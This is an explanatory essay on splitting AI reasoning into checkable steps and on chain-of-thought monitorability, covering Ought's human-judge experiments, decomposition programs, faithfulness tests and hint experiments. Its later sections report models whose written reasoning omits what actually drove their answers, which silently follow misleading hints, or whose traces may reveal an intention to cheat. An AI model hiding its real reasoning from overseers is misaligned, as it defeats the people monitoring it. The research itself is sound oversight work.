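Participants disagreed so much that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. At depth 2, accuracy was 67 per cent with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29, but 55 per cent with the median and a threshold of 75. The 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate. Most people leaned toward believing the claims, even the false ones, so the best settings worked by letting one sceptic overrule everyone else. Some steps also had more judges than others, and this flaw is more serious under those settings because extra judges made a sceptic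 more likely.

### A tree that fooled its judges

One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. In Ought's simplified version, the tree has five steps:

| Step | What the judges saw | What they had to assess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quotations | The reviewer emphasises the film's political view of Chinese history. |
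| 2 | Quotations | The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism. |
| 3 | Quotations | The reviewer describes a politically charged reception. |
| 4 | Quotations | The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. |
| 5 | The four subclaims above | The reviewer is glad that the political statement is spreading despite the ban. |

The tree passed, and because Ought accepted a step in this part of its analysis if the 25th percentile was above 50, roughly three quarters of the judges or more must have found each step likely. But step 5 doesn't follow from the other four. The reviewer was excited about the film because of its artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connects that excitement with the politics. The judges could have noticed this from the text they had. The second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations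 and no sentence in the review directly answered a later claim about it.

The judges reasoned sensibly but accepted another false claim, that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", but he or she meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. Ought put the claim's likelihood at more than 60 per cent given the quotations alone and less than 10 per cent given the whole review. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review and wouldn't fit into a rebuttal of 200 characters.

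With these settings, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. In eight of the nine, the judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. For six of the twelve, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer may show that a film is good by describing its scenes over a long paragraph, with no single sentence that conveys the film is good. Ought expected larger trees to help but hadn't tested this. The answer key may also have been wrong in some cases, since three of the nine claims weren't necessarily false and five of the twelve weren't clearly true.

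Ought warned against applying the results to arguments in general. Its own employees wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and chose claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgements from people who said it had influenced them.

### Readable steps that people can't check

A step is readable if an observer can see everything that went into it and came out of it. It is checkable if readers can reliably tell whether it is valid. Step 5 of the China tree was readable, but most of its judges got it wrong. A shorter step isn't necessarily easier to check, because a single sentence can depend on a fine point of wording. "With B only" in the iron example is also short, but only someone who knows about medicines can check it.

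Unlike an opaque network, people can explain their judgements. A written explanation may reveal that a judge misread a quotation or relied on something outside the text. Explanations are less useful for step 5, where the mistake was to overlook something, because people can't report a thought they didn't have. Judges may also choose a number by feel and find the reasons afterwards.

Neither the relay nor the film-review experiment tested a learned model. Disagreement between people can warn an experimenter that a step is doubtful, but copies of one model would probably disagree less often. A model might also do better than these participants, who had limited time and little practice. The experiments show that people can find short, visible steps hard to judge, and an overseer would still have this problem if a model had written the steps.

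### Wentworth and the infinite bureaucracy

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth cited the relay in arguing against splitting up problems. He called his essay an uncharitable rant and said that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He nicknamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and asked why anyone would expect it to work better than an ordinary one. Its supporters answer that everyone in HCH is trying to help, but Wentworth thought the same was true of most real bureaucrats. In his view, bureaucracies perform badly because even well-meaning people find it hard to coordinate and to divide work so that the parts fit together.

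In the discussion that followed, he described how bad ideas could spread through HCH without an attacker. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the next worker passes it on. An exponentially large tree would produce many such messages, and the ones people found hardest to resist passing on would reach the top, whether or not they were true.

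A relay player had told Wentworth that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work. The player said that eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's published results. It fits the ten-page documents, but not Prize Strings, where players built on each other's work. If this account is accurate, a reader couldn't follow the reasoning from the notes, because they recorded work that didn't contribute to the answer, while all the useful work took place in one person's head.

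A commenter with experience of engineering teams similarly argued that the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, which people will miss if one of them knows only about lasers and another only about algorithms. On the commenter's teams, everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else until their knowledge overlapped heavily. The commenter thought that replacing ten such people with a hundred who each spend a tenth of the time would make the project collapse.

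Wentworth accepted that some problems can be split, as assembly lines show, but he doubted that people solving alignment this way could split every subproblem they met without missing something crucial. This standard is demanding, but it fits Christiano's hope that the method would work on hard questions in general.

Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but thought Wentworth was too confident. He argued that economic theories of why organisations are inefficient generally assume that their members have different interests, which copies of one well-meaning person wouldn't have. HCH also has unlimited free labour for coordination. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though their members mostly shared a goal.

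Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that a group of copies needs to develop a good way of working only once, while a company has to teach it to every employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the plan depended on it, testing it on people should be a high priority. Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it. He estimated that one of the harder Project Euler problems would take more than 250 hours in ten-minute turns, or 1,500 players. If he was right, Ought's relays were far too small to show whether splitting works on hard problems.

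The experiments were small and early, and Ought said that its players might have improved with practice. But this defence makes the idea hard to test, because if splitting starts to help only with thousands of workers, experiments with a hundred people can't count against it. In another discussion, a reader asked whether amplification could succeed even if nobody ever demonstrated it on a hard textbook exercise with human participants. Someone more optimistic about the approach agreed that it could, and pointed out that Ought had planned from early on to use automation to build larger trees.

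Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, thought people could endlessly trade real-world examples for and against splitting. Byun was more interested in how researchers should update on new results, and suggested borrowing practices such as preregistration, which means committing to a method of analysis before seeing the data. Ought had listed the lack of preregistration among the flaws of its film-review experiment. Wentworth's case depends more on his experience of companies than on the relay, which could have failed for too many other reasons to add much support.

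### From human judges to Elicit

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and the film-review report of January 2020 describes the last of them. Ought had still hoped to show that accuracy improves with depth, and that trees of depth 5 could settle more claims than trees of depth 2.

Ought then built Elicit, a tool that initially helped people make forecasts by breaking a question into parts, recording their reasons and attaching probabilities. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argues that human work is too expensive to make good reasoning widely available. Ought planned for people to do most of the thinking at first, with software taking over more of it as they corrected its suggestions. Users would still be able to examine parts of the software's reasoning when they couldn't evaluate the whole. Ought still described factored cognition and factored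 evaluation as "yet unproven approaches", and later returned to them with language models doing the steps.

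## Language-model programs that answer subquestions separately

By 2022, language models could answer many of the small questions that Ought had once needed people for. Elicit had become a research assistant that searches academic papers and answers questions about them, and Ought wanted to build it from short model calls with readable text passing between them. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published that April, explains why.

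### The case for supervising the process

Developers usually train a machine learning system by measuring how good the final result is and adjusting every part of the system in whatever way improves it. Ought wanted people to judge the steps instead. It compared this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, rather than because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

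Ought also used a question about iron supplements as an example. A careful researcher would first clarify what kind of iron and what benefits the asker has in mind, then search for studies. They would check whether each study was a randomised trial, how likely it was to be biased, and whether its participants resembled the asker. They would summarise the studies that passed, or relax the question and search again if none did. People can judge these steps straight away, while it might take years to find out whether the supplements helped, and a system judged on its steps has no final score to game.

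Ought didn't expect the steps themselves to be transparent. It accepted that every neural network is partly shaped by outcomes, because training adjusts each layer to whatever makes the whole network work well. It therefore aimed to limit the amount of unseen computation and of intermediate state that people can't read. Ought thought hidden aims were most likely in models that could conceal extensive knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that people can't follow. A model with little computation and memory for each step has less room to conceal such knowledge. Ought would use interpretability to examine the computation that stayed hidden, and better decomposition would reduce its reliance on interpretability. It didn't say how much unseen computation would be safe, and Byrnes later objected on the basis of what can happen within that computation.

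Training can also make a readable system unreadable. Suppose one model turns a question into a web search and another summarises the results. If developers train each model separately on human examples, the search text means what it appears to mean. But they could almost always get higher ratings by training both models together on users' opinions of the final answer. The first model might then learn odd search terms that happen to make the second write summaries people like. Ought admitted that such training "messes with the meaning of the components", and that soon nobody can interpret them in isolation. It gave the example of MuZero, a game-playing program with three networks. One network looks like a model of how the game develops, but all three are trained together to win, so nothing requires that network to represent the game in a way people could understand.

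Ought hoped that an advanced system could protect its own structure by having one part check every proposed change and reject any that blurred a component's role. A commenter asked why its maintainers would add such a rule when they would face strong pressure to improve the final result. The commenter thought cost was a better reason for components to stay separate, since one vision network could serve many different robots.

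Another commenter doubted that readable systems stay easier to debug as they grow, and suggested that knowing what a network was optimised for, and where, might help more in understanding its failures than reading thousands of lines of human-written code. Ought's own relay gives this some support, since a faulty line went uncorrected through its longest chain.

### Tracing a wrong answer to one call

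*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought put process supervision into practice. A developer starts with a simple program that makes a few model calls, runs it on questions with known answers, and looks for mistakes. A tool called the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) records every call with its input, output and source code. The developer opens the record of a wrong answer and traces the error to the call where it occurred. They then split that call into smaller ones, or give it more context, better instructions or worked examples, and run the program again.

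The team tried this on three tasks from Elicit's work. The first was to say whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The second was to list the experiments in a paper, the groups each experiment compared, and how well each group kept to its treatment (adherence). The third used Qasper, a collection of questions about papers on language processing. In Elicit's original method, one model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered from the top paragraph alone.

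| Question | Test cases | Original method | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did they compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How good was adherence? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Qasper questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The developers hadn't used these test cases while improving the programs. Some of the samples are small, and the rise from 25 to 65 per cent means the program described 13 placebos correctly instead of 5.

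### Repairing one call

In one of the trials, doctors gave patients with sepsis either vitamin C in a sugar solution or the sugar solution alone. The ranking call selected a paragraph reporting that 43 of 46 secondary outcomes did not differ significantly between the vitamin C and placebo groups. The answering call received only that paragraph and did not infer that there was a placebo. The ranking call had not selected another paragraph, which identifies the placebo as "dextrose 5% in water only".

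The trace shows which paragraph the ranking call selected, so the developer can compare it with the correct one. The same fault occurred in all 14 trials that the original method misclassified. Each trial used a placebo, but the ranking call missed the paragraph that stated this most clearly. In ten of them, it found no evidence of a placebo at all.

Reppert and colleagues replaced the single ranking and answer with two branches. One branch lists the groups in the trial, describes each one, and asks whether any looks like a placebo and whether participants could tell which group they were in. The other asks the model about each paragraph separately, to see whether it indicates a placebo. A simple rule then combines the answers. The paragraph that mentions dextrose now gets its own call, even if a ranking model would have placed it low. To describe the placebo, the program compares paragraphs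 in pairs to find the most relevant ones and passes several of them to the answering call. The new program classified 47 of the 48 trials correctly.

The traces also show that nearly all of this improvement came from the paragraph branch. Whenever the other branch found an apparent placebo group, a later call answered that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and the branch ended in "Unclear". In a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, one of the program's answers included the fact that the placebo came in an identical bottle, yet the next call answered that participants could tell the difference. A reader can see from the trace that these two answers conflict, but not what led the model to the second.

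This bad answer did no harm because the paragraph branch's answer overrode it, but that also makes the error easy to miss. In this workflow, developers start from wrong final answers, so they have no reason to open the trace when another call happens to make up for a faulty one. Reppert and colleagues noticed the pattern when they reviewed the traces of a program that was already working well.

For the yes-or-no question, the model calls added little to a much simpler keyword search. Searching for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94 per cent of the trials correctly, using rules that anyone can read in full. But the search described only 10 per cent of the placebos correctly, so that harder task still required the language model.

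### What the repairs consisted of

On the adherence task, the original method made 64 mistakes. In 51 of them it answered "not mentioned" when the paper did mention adherence, and the ranking call caused the error every time. Only 56 of the 135 groups had any information about adherence, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59 per cent, more than the original method's 53.

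To choose paragraphs, the team gave text-davinci-002 each one along with the question, and calculated how likely the model was to reply that the paragraph didn't mention the answer. Paragraphs for which this reply was unlikely went on to the answering stage. The share of relevant paragraphs found rose from 9 to 76 per cent, and accuracy rose to 61 per cent. This step is very opaque because it produces a probability without reasons. A developer can look at the model's other likely replies about the paragraph, but they only hint at the reasons.

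The remaining gain came from showing the model examples of good answers. For a paper on dietary supplements in nursing homes, the program had answered that both groups had good compliance. With examples, it added that daily intake averaged about 400 kilocalories, a detail the experts wanted.

Further splitting didn't reliably help. An extra step that reconsidered all the chosen paragraphs together lowered accuracy on adherence from 61 to 54 per cent, and accuracy was also 54 per cent with a step that filled in missing context. The best program for this task had the same two stages as the original, selecting paragraphs and then answering, and it carried over to Qasper without redesign. The results are good evidence that people can use a trace to improve a program, but weaker evidence for splitting work finely, which clearly helped only on the placebo task.

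The developers also always knew the correct answer, an advantage that an overseer of a superhuman system would lack. Two contract workers wrote an answer to each medical question, and an Ought employee settled on the final version. A call would pass the test if it reached the right answer for a bad reason, or if it failed only on inputs that were not among the 20 or 135 test cases.

Reppert and colleagues expected language models to eventually take over the splitting and the diagnosis. They also suggested distilling complex programs to reduce the computation they need. Distillation would remove the intermediate calls that made the diagnosis possible.

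### One context or several

Separate calls have another advantage, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If a model writes out its reasoning and then answers in the same call, it may not have needed the reasoning. Reppert and colleagues pointed out that if a second call receives the reasoning and nothing else that would let it solve the task, its answer must depend on that text.

A team at Anthropic tested how much difference this makes. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of answering a question such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore:

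- In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one passage and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the passage consists of subquestions and answers. The model asks itself when The Shins formed, writes 1996, asks the same about Paramore, writes 2004, and then chooses "yes".
- In factored decomposition, one call writes the subquestions, and each goes to a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other answers. A final call receives the original question with the list of subquestions and answers.

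If one subquestion depends on the answer to another, the program waits for that answer and writes it into the dependent subquestion. The results come from an early relative of Claude 1.3, a model several generations old. The researchers gave the model 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections, which covered general knowledge, school science and common misconceptions.

They called reasoning faithful if it reflected what actually produced the answer. They couldn't observe this directly, so they used three tests to look for signs of it.

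In the first, they cut the reasoning short after each step and asked for the final answer. If a model gives the same answer with most of the reasoning missing, it probably didn't rely on that reasoning. The score is roughly the average percentage of cases in which shortened reasoning changed the answer.

In the second, they used another call to the model to insert an error into one step, perhaps moving The Shins to 2006, and had the model continue the reasoning from there. If the final answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning.

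The third test added something to the prompt that should not have affected the answer. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer and said they were curious what the model thought. In the other, the correct choice was A in every worked example. When the addition lowered accuracy and the written reasoning didn't mention it, the reasoning had left out one of the causes of the answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
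|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Score when cut short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example answer is A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model answered 79.7 per cent of questions correctly. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 6.3 points, and factored decomposition raised it by only a third as much.

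Comparing the last two columns separates the effect of fresh contexts from the effect of writing subquestions. Most of the improvement in the inserted-mistake test came from the subquestion format, since decomposition in a single context already raised the figure from 9.6 to 28.7 per cent. Against a wrong suggestion, the format did worse than ordinary chain of thought. The improvement there came from fresh contexts, as it did when the researchers cut the reasoning short. The methods hardly differed when every example answer was A, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspected that the small gain for factored decomposition was noise.

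Even in the best of these results, much of the reasoning had no effect on the answer. The researchers estimated that more than two thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that proportion held for factored decomposition, at most half of those errors changed the answer.

### What a fresh context blocks

Everything earlier in a language model's context can affect each word it writes. If a user has just said that they think the answer is "no", this can influence what the model writes about when The Shins formed, without any sign of it in the text. In a fresh context, the model sees only the subquestion about The Shins, so the user's opinion can affect its answer only through the subquestion's wording, where a reader could find it.

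Fresh contexts also stop the answers from influencing each other. A model that dates one band to 1996 can't adjust the other band's date to fit a particular conclusion, because the second call contains nothing from the first.

The first and last calls don't have this protection, because the model sees the original question when it chooses the subquestions and again when it combines the answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues warned that in the final call the model could still ignore answers that didn't fit its bias, which may explain part of the remaining 9.2-point drop. In the iron example, a model biased toward recommending a supplement could leave out the question of whether one might do harm. The recommendation would then be slanted even though every answer in the log was honest.

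Blocking information can also remove something the model needs. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, got no answer, and asked them again without fixing them. In another experiment, users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking a question. A model that ignored those opinions would have disagreed with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7 per cent of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7 per cent with chain of thought. The researchers didn't count the higher rate as greater faithfulness, because the model had openly discussed the user's views in its reasoning and the subquestions had probably left those views out.

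None of this changes what happens inside a subcall. The model could have learned "1996" as a fact or guessed it from similar bands. The tests remove or alter each subquestion and its answer as a unit, then measure the effect on the final call. They can show that the final answer depended on "1996", but not how the subcall produced it.

Fresh contexts also don't help against a bias that every copy of the model shares. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct access to the model's real reasoning, and said future tools for studying its internals might change their conclusions.

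### The same method on newer models

In September 2026, Luo, Nahian and colleagues rebuilt factored decomposition for three newer open models in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, using questions that invite stereotypes. In one, a woman in a wheelchair takes notes at a conference while a blonde woman confidently answers questions. The model has to answer which of them knew her material, but the text doesn't give enough information to tell.

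The researchers changed one detail at a time, such as the wheelchair, and measured how much the model's answers shifted. They compared this with how often that detail appeared as a reason in the model's explanations. The table shows the correlation between the two, which would be 1 if details appeared as reasons in proportion to their real effect on the answers.

| Model | Ordinary explanation | Factored decomposition | Removal | Both methods |
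|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

Factored decomposition improved the figure for every model, but by less than the uncertainty in a sample of 100 questions. A second measure was how well the explanation helps another model predict the answer to an altered question. Decomposition slightly improved the two Qwen models' scores on this measure and lowered Gemma's.

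Factored decomposition did not, however, reduce the number of hidden influences, which the researchers defined as details that had a large effect on the answer but seldom appeared in the explanation. They found 12 of these for Qwen3.5-27B. Luo and colleagues give two reasons, both of which already applied in 2023. A subquestion can itself contain the detail that causes the bias, and the model sees the whole text when it decides what to ask. For example, when the question is about a particular woman in a wheelchair, it is hard to write useful subquestions that don't mention her.

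Their own method, called removal in the table, extends the idea of blocking information. The model first answers the question and explains its answer. A second model then deletes every detail that the explanation didn't rely on, and the first model answers the shortened question in a fresh context. For example, if the wheelchair played no part in the explanation, the shortened question leaves it out. Removal halved the number of hidden influences on Qwen3.5-27B to six.

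The number didn't fall on Qwen3.5-9B, because that model gave different reasons each time, so the method deleted different details. The method also depends on the second model to identify the details correctly. Like factored decomposition, it controls what information goes into a step but doesn't reveal how the model uses that information.

### Whether splitting still costs accuracy

The loss of four points in 2023 might have been a weakness of early models. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that there is a more lasting reason for it. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model can see, and M the messages that one call passes to the next. Since the messages come from C, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality guarantees that

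I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A set of notes on a document can't tell the reader more about the answer than the document itself does.

Their experiments compared a single model with several kinds of team on questions that required several facts in succession. Each had the same budget of thinking tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes before it answers. In the team most like factored decomposition, one model call splits the question into roughly independent parts, other calls work on the parts, and a last call combines the results. With up to 10,000 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 42.6 per cent across four models and two sets of questions, and this team averaged 39.9. With 1,000 tokens, the figures were 41.8 and 36.9.

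Teams whose members all saw the whole question came much closer, at 42.0 to 42.3 per cent with the larger budget. The gap therefore seems to come from dividing up the information rather than from using several calls. When Tran and Kiela tested a range of Gemini versions without a limit on thinking, the single model usually did slightly better than a team that worked in sequence.

The inequality describes the best anyone could do with C, but real models don't make perfect use of a long or confusing text. When the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the team that worked in sequence did better than the single model.

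Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use this to explain why studies of agent teams disagree. A single model makes more mistakes as its context fills up, while a team loses information at each handoff. Suppose every step adds k tokens to the context, every extra token raises the chance of failure at a rate λ, each handoff note is s tokens long, and each handoff causes a loss h. (They measure failures as −log(1 − ε), where ε is the probability that a step fails, so that the losses over many steps add up.) Agents that do one step each then beat a single model once the number of steps exceeds

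2(h + λs) / λk.

In their illustration, λ is 0.000005, k is 400, s is 300 and h is 0.02. The formula gives 21.5, so splitting is worthwhile from the 22nd step onward.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on a task in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, keeps the running balance of an account. Some entries release a sum that an earlier entry put on hold but identify it only by reference number, so a new agent must find the amount in the handoff note. From separate measurements of the two drawbacks, Anchan and Sen predicted that a team of agents doing five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at 10 steps. The team did better in all three tests, which had 20, 50 and 100 steps.

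Stronger models show the same pattern on suitable tasks. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which facts about several investors were scattered through long tables of prices. A program designed by experts, which made separate calls for each investor, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 at a slightly higher cost. Teams designed by software gained at most 6.6 points. GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6 with the experts' program, since splitting a task can't help much when a model already fails at the small steps.

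Splitting therefore still lowers accuracy on questions that fit easily into one context, but it can improve accuracy on long tasks. None of these comparisons uses the strongest models of late 2026. They also leave the trade-off from 2023 partly unresolved, because Tran and Kiela measured accuracy but not faithfulness, while Luo and colleagues measured faithfulness but not accuracy.

On long tasks, developers who care only about results now have their own reason to keep the work in separate pieces, which eases one of Ought's worries. But they will choose the size of the pieces for performance. In Anchan and Sen's model, the best number of steps for each agent is about √(2h/λk), or between four and five in their illustration. If a better language model handles long contexts so well that λ falls to a quarter of its value, the best number doubles. Progress in using long contexts would push developers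 toward larger steps, with more computation inside each one.

At the opposite extreme, a program by Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without an error. Each call to the model chose a single move, and several calls voted on each move. The program passed on the complete position of the discs, so the handoffs lost almost nothing. With a million handoffs, even a one-in-a-thousand loss at each would have made success practically impossible. Anyone can check a move against the puzzle's rules without knowing how the model chose it, but few of the questions people want to ask an AI system have steps that can be checked this way.

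### Models that call themselves

In the programs that Ought built, a person decided how to split the work. In newer systems, the model often decides while it is running. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* reports that the open model Qwen2.5-72B produced usable splits in most cases.

The researchers checked 120 of these splits by hand. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that splitting a question doesn't supply facts the model lacks, but helps the model say "I don't know".

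*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a model can call itself on parts of a problem. With GPT-5, the system generally solved the tasks that other methods solved and some that they didn't. The number of subcalls varied greatly between models. On one test of long texts, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 subcalls per question it got right. Few people would read 500 exchanges to check one answer, even if every line of the complete log is readable.

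A system may not keep the log. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model has two tools, one that hands a subtask to a fresh context and one that returns the result. The system discards the reasoning in between, which lets a model with a small working context carry out computations that would need an exponentially longer context if it worked in one continuous passage. The caller therefore sees only the answer, as in Christiano's original scheme, and a developer who wants to inspect the reasoning has to save it separately.

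Researchers disagree about how much the subcalls contribute. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compares a system that makes subcalls with one that makes none and instead revises its own programs for searching the text, and finds that recursion helps only marginally. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), letting subcalls make further subcalls lowered accuracy and greatly increased the running time. On one question about how often a label occurred, the model took more than 12 minutes and printed long derivations instead of the answer in the requested form.

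The raw logs from that study also contain a current example of the problem with "With B only". The subcalls were supposed to search the text they were given, but some returned mathematical and physical constants that the model had learned in training. A caller that receives only the number cannot determine whether it came from the text or from training.

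## Reasoning traces: does the written text show the work?

Current reasoning models write out their thinking in one continuous passage before they answer, so they don't need a program that sends out subcalls. This passage is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. For the iron question, the trace might read: "The test gives 11, which is below the normal range, so the iron is low. The asker takes tablets A and B. Iron interferes with B only. They can take a supplement but should ask a pharmacist about tablet B first."

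The content is close to the seven rows of the iron log, but the model produces it in a different way.

| | Tree of subcalls | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| What a step can draw on | Its own question | The whole conversation and everything written so far |
| Where a step ends | At the answer a subcall returns | Wherever a reader decides to draw the line |
| What reaches later steps | Text | Text, plus some of the network's internal state |
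| What training rewards | Usually the answer to each subquestion | Mostly the final answer |

Call 7 in the log received only a question and the names of some medicines, but in the trace, the model writes "Iron interferes with B only" with the whole conversation in its context. If the asker has mentioned a friend who swears by iron tablets, the remark can affect that sentence without appearing in it. In the 2023 tests of question decomposition, fresh contexts blocked some of this influence but reduced accuracy.

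A trace also isn't divided into clear steps. The network produces it one token at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run from input to output. Nobody can judge a token such as "only" as a step by itself. A sentence is a more convenient unit, but the model may have settled on the pharmacist while it was still writing about the blood test. A developer who doubts call 7 can rerun it by itself. To rerun one step of a trace, they would have to choose where the step begins and how much of the earlier text to keep.

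Some information never passes through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. When it processes a later token, its higher layers can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, whether or not any of that appeared in the text. But this information can only move up the stack. To get a result from the top layers back to the bottom, the model has to write it as text and read it back.

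The last row of the table has both a drawback and an advantage for the reader. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many traces, and training makes those that led to highly rewarded answers more likely. This process doesn't require the text to be accurate, but it also doesn't penalize incriminating text, so a trace may contain things that training discourages in the answers, such as an intention to cheat. The reader doesn't have this advantage with a tree in which an overseer has graded every answer.

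The older worry still applies in full, because each forward pass is as opaque as call 7, and a bias in the model can affect every sentence it writes. Reasoning traces also raise a new worry, that the model may not need the written reasoning to reach its answer. A justification for an answer the model had already reached could look the same as reasoning that led to it.

### Legible, complete and causally responsible

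In 2022, the AI researcher Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing language models through externalized reasoning. The model would think in text, and people would build tools to automate oversight of that text. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought replied that this was close to Ought's own bet on supervising the process. Ought wanted the reasoning to be legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion, and the results to be as good as those of systems trained only on outcomes.

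Reasoning is legible if a reader can understand it, complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered, and causally responsible if it produced the conclusion. A trace can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The iron trace is legible, but it is incomplete if the friend's enthusiasm changed the recommendation. A trace that discussed the friend would still not be causally responsible if the model had settled on its recommendation before writing any of it.

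Stuhlmüller thought the main difference between the two plans was that Ought avoided training the whole chain of reasoning on its final result, while Lanham's proposal left that open. Ought relied on separate contexts to enforce completeness and causal responsibility. Stuhlmüller also expected separate steps to scale to more complex tasks than a single text that only grows at the end.

Developers of reasoning models instead had the model work in a single context and rewarded it for the result. This design doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is complete or that it causes the answer, so researchers have to test for both.

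### Text that people can follow

Traces do best on legibility. OpenAI describes its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor at present. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind used a fixed prompt to have a language model rate traces for legibility and for coverage, which is close to Stuhlmüller's completeness. Leading models scored well. But a coverage rating can miss omissions, because a trace may contain all the reasoning needed to justify an answer and still leave out what influenced the model.

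Korbak and colleagues attribute the readable English to pretraining, in which models learn from human text and develop a strong tendency to use words as people do. They warn that this tendency may fade if developers greatly expand training that rewards only final answers, because little would then keep the text readable. Earlier research had already found models drifting away from ordinary English under such rewards.

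A trace can be easy to follow and still contain bad reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines traces in which a model takes a plainly illogical step and continues without comment. To test whether the models could recognise such steps, the researchers had each model rate its own traces in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 questions where a person had confirmed an error, and DeepSeek R1 did so in both of its questions with confirmed errors. The researchers took this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors.

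That reading is generous. Claude also flagged a step in 40 of the other 56 questions, so its flags are weak evidence. People also often spot mistakes on rereading that they missed while writing. Still, these errors were visible in the text, and a careful reader could have caught them without access to the network. This is the most favorable case for a written trace, but the film-review judges at Ought showed how often readers miss such errors.

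### Hint experiments

Completeness is harder to test, because researchers must know what influenced the answer before they can notice that the trace leaves it out. They usually add an influence themselves, as the 2023 tests of question decomposition did with a user's wrong suggestion. In a hint experiment, researchers ask the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the option the hint points to, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

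*Beyond the Black Box*, a 2025 article by Siegel and Turpin for the AI company Scale, gives the example of a prompt containing the sentence "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A". A model in their experiments would learn that A earned the reward and then write reasons why A was correct, without mentioning the professor. Korbak and colleagues cite a paper published earlier that year by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as part of the evidence that traces represent a model's reasoning incompletely.

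*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (March 2026) reports a much larger set of results, covering 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. The researchers looked for an acknowledgement of the hint in the trace and, separately, in the answer shown to the user.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the trace only | 55.4% |
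| In the trace and the visible answer | 32.3% |
| In the visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. Reading the traces raises this to 88 per cent, which is the strongest evidence in these experiments for reading them. But in about 1,240 cases the model followed a misleading hint and left no sign of it in the trace or the answer.

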